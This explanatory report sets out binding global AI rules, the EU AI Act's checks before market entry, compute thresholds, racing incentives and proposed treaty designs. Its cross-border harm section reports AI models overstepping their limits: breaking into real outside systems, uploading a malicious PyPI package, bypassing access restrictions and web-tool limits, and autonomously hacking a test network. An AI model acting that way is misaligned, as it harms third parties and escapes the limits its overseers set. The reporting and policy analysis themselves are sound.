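# Binding global rules for advanced AI and the EU AI Act's checks before market entry

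## What binding rules and checks before market entry are

A binding rule for artificial intelligence (AI) creates a legal duty, unlike a pledge or declaration, which its makers can drop without breaking the law. Some researchers, campaigners and governments want binding international rules for the most powerful AI. A pre-market check is any examination, by the company itself or by someone else, that must be finished before the company may sell or use a product. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in fields such as hiring, policing and medical devices, is binding across the EU's 27 member states and includes pre-market checks. These checks are milder than their reputation, because in most cases the company that built the AI will examine it itself, and the most capable general-purpose models need no approval from a public authority before release.

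### From promises to supranational law

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government chooses to make. An AI developer may, for example, publish a policy of testing each new model for dangerous abilities. The policy creates no legal duty, and the developer can change it at any time. If the developer breaks the promise, critics can complain and customers can leave, but a court normally cannot enforce it unless it became part of a contract or misled consumers.

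Governments do much the same when they sign a joint declaration, usually at a summit. A state that later ignores the declaration damages its reputation and may lose goodwill at the next negotiation, but no other signatory can take it to court.

A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it, or formally consent to it, usually after signing. If one of them breaks it, the others can protest, suspend their own obligations in serious cases, or go to an international court or arbitrator if both sides have accepted one. No police force enforces treaties, and many let a party withdraw after giving notice. A treaty on AI would normally apply to a developer only once the state with power over that developer had passed a national law to carry the treaty out. Some treaties, called framework conventions, set principles and institutions first and leave the detailed duties to later protocols.

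Supranational law comes from a body above the state and applies directly inside the member states. EU regulations are the standard example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It ends with the usual formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company in Lisbon must therefore obey it even if the Portuguese parliament has not acted. A company that breaks such a regulation risks a fine or an order to withdraw its product. A member state that fails to apply it can be taken to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties.

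An EU regulation does not bind countries outside the EU, but it can bind their companies. The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Binding rules were unusual when the EU adopted them. The legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

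The AI Act also combines binding and voluntary rules. Developers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign a code of practice that helps them meet their legal duties. Those duties apply either way, so a developer that does not sign must show by some other adequate means that it complies.

### How strict a check can be

The mildest form of control before release is notification, where the company tells an authority what it is about to sell and may then go ahead without waiting for an answer. The EU uses this system for cosmetics. Before a new shampoo goes on sale, the company responsible for it files the details in a database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

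A company must do more under self-declaration. It checks its own product against the legal requirements, keeps a file of the evidence and signs a declaration that the product complies. Most teddy bears are sold this way, which is allowed if European technical standards cover their hazards and the manufacturer has followed them. The CE marking on the label is the manufacturer's own statement of compliance, and it can appear on a bear that no authority has examined.

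In third-party certification, an outside organisation examines the product. EU law calls this organisation a notified body. It is usually private, and a member state designates it for the task. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. A gas cooker, for example, needs a certificate from a notified body before anyone may sell it.

Approval, in the strict sense, is a decision by a public authority that is required before anyone may sell or use a product. For example, a manufacturer cannot put a new car model on EU roads until a national authority has granted it type approval.

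When an authority is slow or short of staff, a new car has to wait because it can't be sold without approval, while the shampoo and the teddy bear go on sale regardless. If either turns out to be dangerous, a market surveillance authority, the public body that inspects products already on the market, has to find it and order its withdrawal. Requiring approval brings public scrutiny earlier but delays sales, and it depends on the authority understanding the product well enough to judge it.

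The AI Act relies on notification, self-declaration and third-party certification, and only rarely on approval. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows where each appears. A company that develops one of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the legal criterion, or of learning that it will. A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to a pre-market check because of its use or the product it is part of. Its developer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

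Conformity assessment mostly takes the form of internal control, in which the company declares its own compliance. The company verifies its quality management, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. For a minority of systems, a notified body carries out the assessment. According to the European Union's preamble to the Omnibus, among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, this currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance.

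### The AI Act in outline

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If a supermarket chain sifts job applications with a tool sold by a software company, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on providers. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems and models that exist solely for scientific research.

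Under the AI Act, nobody may market or use AI that leads people into significantly harmful decisions, either by manipulating them or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people. The Act also bans AI that scores citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicts crimes from a person's profile alone, builds face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, or reads employees' or pupils' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. These newer bans can apply to a provider that didn't intend such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

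The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except in cases such as abducted children, imminent terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. In those cases, a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand or, in an emergency, receive the request within 24 hours. This authorisation covers how the police use the system, not whether a company may sell it.

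High-risk systems are lawful, subject to the pre-market check. A system can become high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law on that product calls for third-party assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in question, among them those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Or it can become high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas:

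- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Transparency duties are lighter and don't involve an examination before release. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

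The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many AI systems. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these rules. Software that fits none of these descriptions, such as a spam filter, needs no pre-market check under the Act.

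### Why systems and models have separate rules

An AI system is the finished application people use, and a model is the trained component inside it. According to *Recital 97*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Austrian regulator RTR adds that the only models the Act covers are general-purpose ones. A small model that only spots cracks in railway track therefore comes under the Act, if at all, through the system that contains it.

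The Act separates the duties for general-purpose models from those for high-risk systems because of where the risks come from. The same language model can sit inside a recipe app and inside a tool that helps officials examine asylum applications. Only the asylum tool is high-risk, because Annex III classifies systems by intended use and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The model's developer often does not know what others build with it. The company behind the asylum tool cannot see how the developer trained the model, and can hardly vouch for its own product without that information. The European Commission makes a similar argument in its published answers on the Act. It says that many downstream systems are built on general-purpose models, so the providers of those models must understand them well enough to let others integrate them and comply with the Act. A company that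 builds a system on its own model must meet both sets of duties.

In practice, the boundary between AI models and AI systems can be unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that existing definitions of "AI model" are sparse and fragmented, and that many derive from the definition of a system. This is awkward for the AI Act, which assigns duties based on the difference. The distinction is currently being tested by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has an interface. It says it cannot be more precise because the law does not define an agent.

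### Which rules apply now

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
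| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. No company has to complete a conformity assessment under the Act, so a provider can lawfully launch a new tool for ranking job applicants without one. The provider must still follow other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, and medical devices that contain AI must still pass the checks required by medical device law.

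Older guides give 2 August 2026 as the date for the Annex III uses, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now lists as the original date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) rightly warns companies not to treat the postponement as a general pause, since the rules on models and most transparency duties kept their dates. It also lists machinery among the products that must comply in 2028, but the Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

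A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin on the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before the relevant date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### How to calculate training compute

Some duties for general-purpose models depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. For large language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

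C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

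For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the second figure is above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold past which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and places extra duties on its provider.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give the same formula with P in place of N. The formula fits dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Providers may instead calculate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations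 per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP.

Either way the figure is an estimate, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. For the model at 9 × 10^24, the true value could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 line. When checking a model against that line, providers must include the compute that generated private synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. They may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned, so a small model can be more capable than its total suggests.

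Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training is finished, whereas a model's abilities only show up in tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, calls it the best available proxy for what a model will be able to do. The study adds that outsiders can verify training compute and that it singles out the developers with the most money. It also reports that compute used in the main, early phase of training is now less closely linked to capability. Newer models gain part of their ability from extra computation while they answer a question, and the formula does not count that computation.

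## Why national laws and voluntary promises may not be enough

Supporters of binding international rules usually argue that AI can do harm across borders, that companies can withdraw their promises, that a developer that is careful when others are not may lose out to them, and that a strict national law may drive developers to a laxer country. These arguments need different evidence, and some are much better supported than others. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

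### Harm that crosses borders

A government can regulate the AI that people build or use on its territory, but it has little power over a model built abroad that affects its citizens. This limit hardly matters for much of what the AI Act covers. If a Spanish employer uses an unfair hiring tool, most of the victims are in Spain, and the authorities there can act against the employer. Hacking is harder to deal with. A criminal in Brazil could use an American model to attack a hospital in Kenya, and the Kenyan government would have no practical way to make the developer add safeguards.

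The strongest evidence that AI can carry out such attacks alone comes from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

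The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 rightly warns that the result does not mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. But the test is still informative for the argument about borders, because a thief who copied the model, or a foreign developer who released a similar one without protections, would have something close to what the institute tested. The missing security team is a more serious limitation, since a well-run company would have one.

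AI models have also broken into real systems by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how three models from the developer Anthropic attacked the systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises that should have stayed inside a practice environment, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left that environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta has disclosed a similar accident, according to IBA Global Insight's *AI accountability*, a collection from the International Bar Association.

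A larger search brought Anthropic's total to four models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that none of them had decided to break out, since Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. One uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers around the world download Python code. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

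In October 2026 Anthropic reported milder cases, some from everyday internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, its main model family, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for internal evaluations.

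The October cases are weak evidence for global rules. An American company's model misused American government websites, and American law can deal with that. The PyPI upload is closer to what supporters fear, because a mistake in one company's test could have reached programmers in any country.

Supporters of binding global rules often compare AI with older dangers that governments manage together. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog likens the present gap in AI governance to the one that led states to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argues that no single state or industry group can fill it.

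Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Nuclear weapons take rare expertise to build and outsiders can monitor their production, whereas AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. This makes national rules less adequate, but it would also make global rules harder to enforce. For now, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, so governments have only a few developers to watch.

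### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people to make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

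On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains this commitment. Some readers doubt that the company ever promised to stop even if its rivals did not. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a related statement promised delays "if needed" without mentioning what rivals might do, and adds that it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too.

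Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it had expected the thresholds to be clear, but it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. For example, its models do well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

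Anthropic's new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that has just dropped a promise has an interest in blaming its rivals, so these statements are better evidence of how Anthropic justifies its decision than of what would have happened if it had paused.

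The February decision shows that a developer can withdraw its best-known safety promise two and a half years after making it without breaking any law. But Anthropic says that, while it lasted, the promise pushed the company to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. A voluntary promise can therefore become law after companies have tried it out.

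Governments can withdraw binding rules too. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, the EU postponed its high-risk duties shortly before they would have applied, and many treaties have an exit clause. But a company cannot release itself from a statute or a treaty. It has to persuade a government to release it, usually through a public procedure that gives opponents time to object.

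### Competition that punishes caution

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. Caution means testing thoroughly and delaying a model that looks dangerous. The table gives each side's payoff in invented numbers, where higher is better.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

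If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were cautious, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A still gains by racing even if it fully believes that B will be cautious.

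A penalty can solve it. Let p be the chance that an inspector detects racing and F the penalty, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Racing then costs pF on average. A racer expects 4 − pF against a cautious rival and 2 − pF against a racing one. Caution is better in both cases when

pF > 1

A penalty of 5 makes caution the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 20%, and a penalty of 2 only if it is above 50%. A penalty of 1 or less is not enough even if detection is certain. The required penalty also grows with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection times the penalty would have to exceed 7, so a penalty of 5 would never be enough. A country's courts can impose such a penalty on a company, but a powerful state would face one only if other states were willing to accept the losses they would suffer by imposing it.

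Now suppose joint caution is worth 4 to each side and racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because even the winner of a race faces the risks of an unsafe model.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best by doing what it expects B to do, whether that is being cautious or racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it can settle on either joint caution or a race. The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability q, caution brings A 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and racing brings 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Caution is better when q is above one half. No penalty for racing is necessary if each side can see enough of the other's work to be reasonably confident that it will be cautious.

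Penalties still help in the assurance game because they reduce the trust each side needs. With an expected penalty of pF, caution is better when q is above (1 − pF)/2. A penalty of 5 with only a 10% chance of detection lowers the required trust from 50% to 25%. The same penalty would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because an expected penalty of 0.5 is too small to make caution the better choice.

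Developers find it harder to trust one another as their number grows. Suppose that developer A has five rivals, that joint caution fails if even one of them races, and that each rival independently has an 80% chance of being cautious. The chance that all five are cautious is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which is too low for A to risk caution without a penalty for racing.

Whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they believe. A developer is in an assurance game if it expects a careless race to end in disaster for everyone, including the winner, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the danger is small or that it could control the result. Anthropic's current policy resembles a move in an assurance game. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly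 capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay when it is clearly in the lead. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

These promises don't settle the matter, because a developer that secretly preferred to race would have good reason to make them too. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said no company can slow down without regulation, but this doesn't settle it either, because it could be true in either game. Governments may also see the payoffs differently from companies, for example if they expect a military advantage from being first.

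In the example, each side chooses only once, but real developers choose again with every new model. If they can observe each other, the threat of a future race may keep both careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. This too depends on reliable information about rivals' actions, so the case for inspection is stronger than the case for heavy penalties. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

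### Companies that move to lax jurisdictions

There is little evidence for the common claim that strict laws drive developers abroad. When California considered a safety bill for frontier models in 2024, the state's Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill would make AI business "too risky in California". The governor vetoed it, so nobody knows whether companies would have left. Druzin and colleagues, who quote the warning, also cite researchers who expect clear technical requirements and early contact with regulators to support innovation.

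If a law covers only models trained in a particular place, a developer can avoid it by training them elsewhere. The EU AI Act instead covers AI offered on the EU market, wherever it was trained, so a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai can escape the Act only by giving up its European customers.

However, rules on sales might not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own offices, in a country with no rules on such use. One of the Anthropic models that attacked outside systems was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The relocation argument is therefore most convincing for what developers do before release. Even then, data centres are expensive to move and skilled staff may refuse to go.

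### Whether states already have a duty to act

Some lawyers think that international law already requires states to regulate dangerous AI. Druzin and colleagues base this view on the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Small island states used the same reasoning in early climate negotiations, when the science was less firm than it is now. In 1991 their representative said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and explained that they could not wait for it to be conclusive.

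The paper first has to extend the precautionary principle beyond the environment. It cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and world trade rules that let a state provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is insufficient. It then argues that the principle can require action as well as permit it. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions where the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In an earlier dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, it held that prudence and caution required Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate by exchanging information about the risks.

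The last part of the argument rests on the right to life. Human rights treaties bind states and place no direct duties on AI companies, but Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must protect people from private threats to their lives, including AI that escapes human control. This duty would also allow the argument to be raised before human rights courts and committees, which already hear complaints, whereas it may be difficult to find an international court with power to rule on precaution in AI.

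The principle's legal status and meaning are disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Others, including the leading international lawyer James Crawford, have read it as a justification for regulating, not a duty to regulate. On that reading, the principle could help a country defend its AI rules against a trade complaint, but could not force an unwilling country to adopt any.

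In their most far-reaching proposal, Druzin and colleagues suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe before states allow them on the market. That would amount to a worldwide approval requirement, far stricter than the AI Act. They concede that shifting the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

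Recent climate rulings have made the general duty of care firmer. According to a post on a Columbia Law School blog, the International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunal both treat due diligence as an objective standard rather than one each state largely defines for itself. What the standard requires depends on factors including scientific and technological information and the risk of harm. But those rulings drew on decades of climate science, and the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is much less settled.

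Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given tech leaders' warnings about its dangers. Such warnings would also strengthen a case based on due diligence, since a government that has heard them can hardly claim it did not know about the dangers.

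Even if the duty exists, it would not replace a treaty. Two states could both meet it with laws that use different tests and thresholds, and neither would have to let the other inspect its laboratories. The duty would give states a reason to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on the rules.

### Doubts about the size of the risk

Critics of global rules often begin by arguing that the dangers of AI are uncertain. In the debate over the California bill, the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill's scenarios as "speculative fiction". The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. Experts do disagree about the danger. In a 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers, though not a majority, said that AI could cause a catastrophe this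 century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many who warn of extinction think that it is unlikely or that nobody can estimate its probability.

Critics often cite Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who argues that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful medicine. But for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein favours a large margin of safety, provided regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. Druzin and colleagues reasonably conclude that his work supports some regulation of extreme AI risks. Sunstein's work gives less support to costly measures such as a general ban.

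The 2026 test results have narrowed part of this disagreement. They show that a model can break into a hardened network unaided, and governments can justify rules on hacking without taking any view on extinction. The results are much weaker evidence on whether humans could lose control of AI altogether. Anthropic, which can study its own models directly, still reports that it cannot tell how dangerous some of their abilities are.

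Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in an abstract posted by International Law Reporter (2025) that debates about AI fixate on extremes, from universal benefit to existential doom, and neglect who gains, who loses and who decides. He worries that power is passing from governments to a few companies. His argument suggests that a treaty concerned only with catastrophe would miss much of what is already going wrong, though it is not an argument against international rules.

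McGinnis would postpone regulation until governments know more, because early rules may lock in mistakes. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company issued five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, and stopped listing specific safeguards for future models because it found such lists too rigid. If states had written the same lists into a treaty, they would have had to renegotiate them. Training compute thresholds could also become outdated as capability comes to depend less on the main phase of training. A framework convention would reduce the problem, but states would still have to agree on its later protocols.

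Waiting is also risky because treaties usually take years, while only about eight months passed between the first AI success on the institute's weakly defended network and its report on Zero Energy. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, goes furthest. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without waiting for "another warning shot". If such a ban proved mistaken, society would have lost large benefits. A duty to report incidents and let inspectors test models would be far easier to correct, so the danger of premature rules is a better argument against bans than against international rules in general.

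The remaining objection is that existing law can adapt. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2019 that existing or more targeted regulation could deal with many of the problems that prompt calls for precaution. The laws since passed in California and New York show that legislators can act. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, also gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring governments to predict every danger. But Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain for AI agents, especially in the liability of the companies that develop the underlying models.

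Liability works best when harm is common and easy to trace, and when the company responsible can afford to pay. An attack that disabled hospitals in several countries might meet none of these conditions. Victims would have to show, often in a foreign court, which model the attackers used and why its developer was at fault. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns.

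## How a binding international agreement could work

States that wanted a treaty to fill these gaps would have to agree on five things. The first is the trigger, the event that brings a duty into force, such as a plan to train a model above a certain size. The second is the duty itself, which might be an audit, a licence or a ban. The other three are how to verify compliance, who decides disputed cases, and the consequences of a breach. A proposal can set strict terms for one of these points and almost none for another.

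### Five designs

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention whose members would negotiate later protocols through a standing conference. States can join such a treaty while they still disagree about a lot, but this approach usually causes delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN's framework convention on climate change did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it.

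To limit the delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the first treaty would set detailed duties, including bans on some kinds of advanced AI. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and an institution would verify compliance from the start. Villalobos and Maas see signs of agreement in UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. But almost any government can accept that phrase, and it doesn't specify anything an inspector could measure.

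*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could train large models as long as they passed audits. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set a threshold of training compute and examine the inner workings of each model above it at intervals during development, while accredited private auditors checked the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

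This depends on tests that experts consider immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They don't say what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge were. They are also inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but they provide for a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes.

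A cap on training compute avoids such judgements. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes that states ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above 10^21. Human-level AI would be illegal however little compute it took. The rest of the draft has little detail. States would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate about an agency. They would refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, and would settle disputes by negotiation.

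The strictest of the five is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to report runs above 10^22 in advance. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a facility that an international agency monitors. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. States could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes, even against a country that had never joined.

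The two drafts that ban large training runs differ in details that would matter in practice. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, so Miotti's ban on possession would now make many existing models illegal. The If Anyone Builds It draft limits only further training of these models and lets people keep using them, because many can already be downloaded by anyone. Miotti also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that its run did not count. The later draft closes this loophole by counting operations in any format.

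*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of models or companies. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country regulates its developers properly, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. The proposal leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to take longer to govern.

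| Design | Trigger | Duty | Verification | Who decides | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Mostly left to protocols | General commitments, with some bans from the start | An institution, from the start if possible | Conference of the members | Possible loss of market access or shared benefits |
| Conditional treaty | Compute threshold set by safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Chip sales, cloud providers' reports, remote sensing, inspections | Safety institutes | Left to each state |
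| Compute cap | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Regulation above the lower figure, a ban above the higher | States' own reports at first | Yearly conference, later an agency | Referral to the Security Council |
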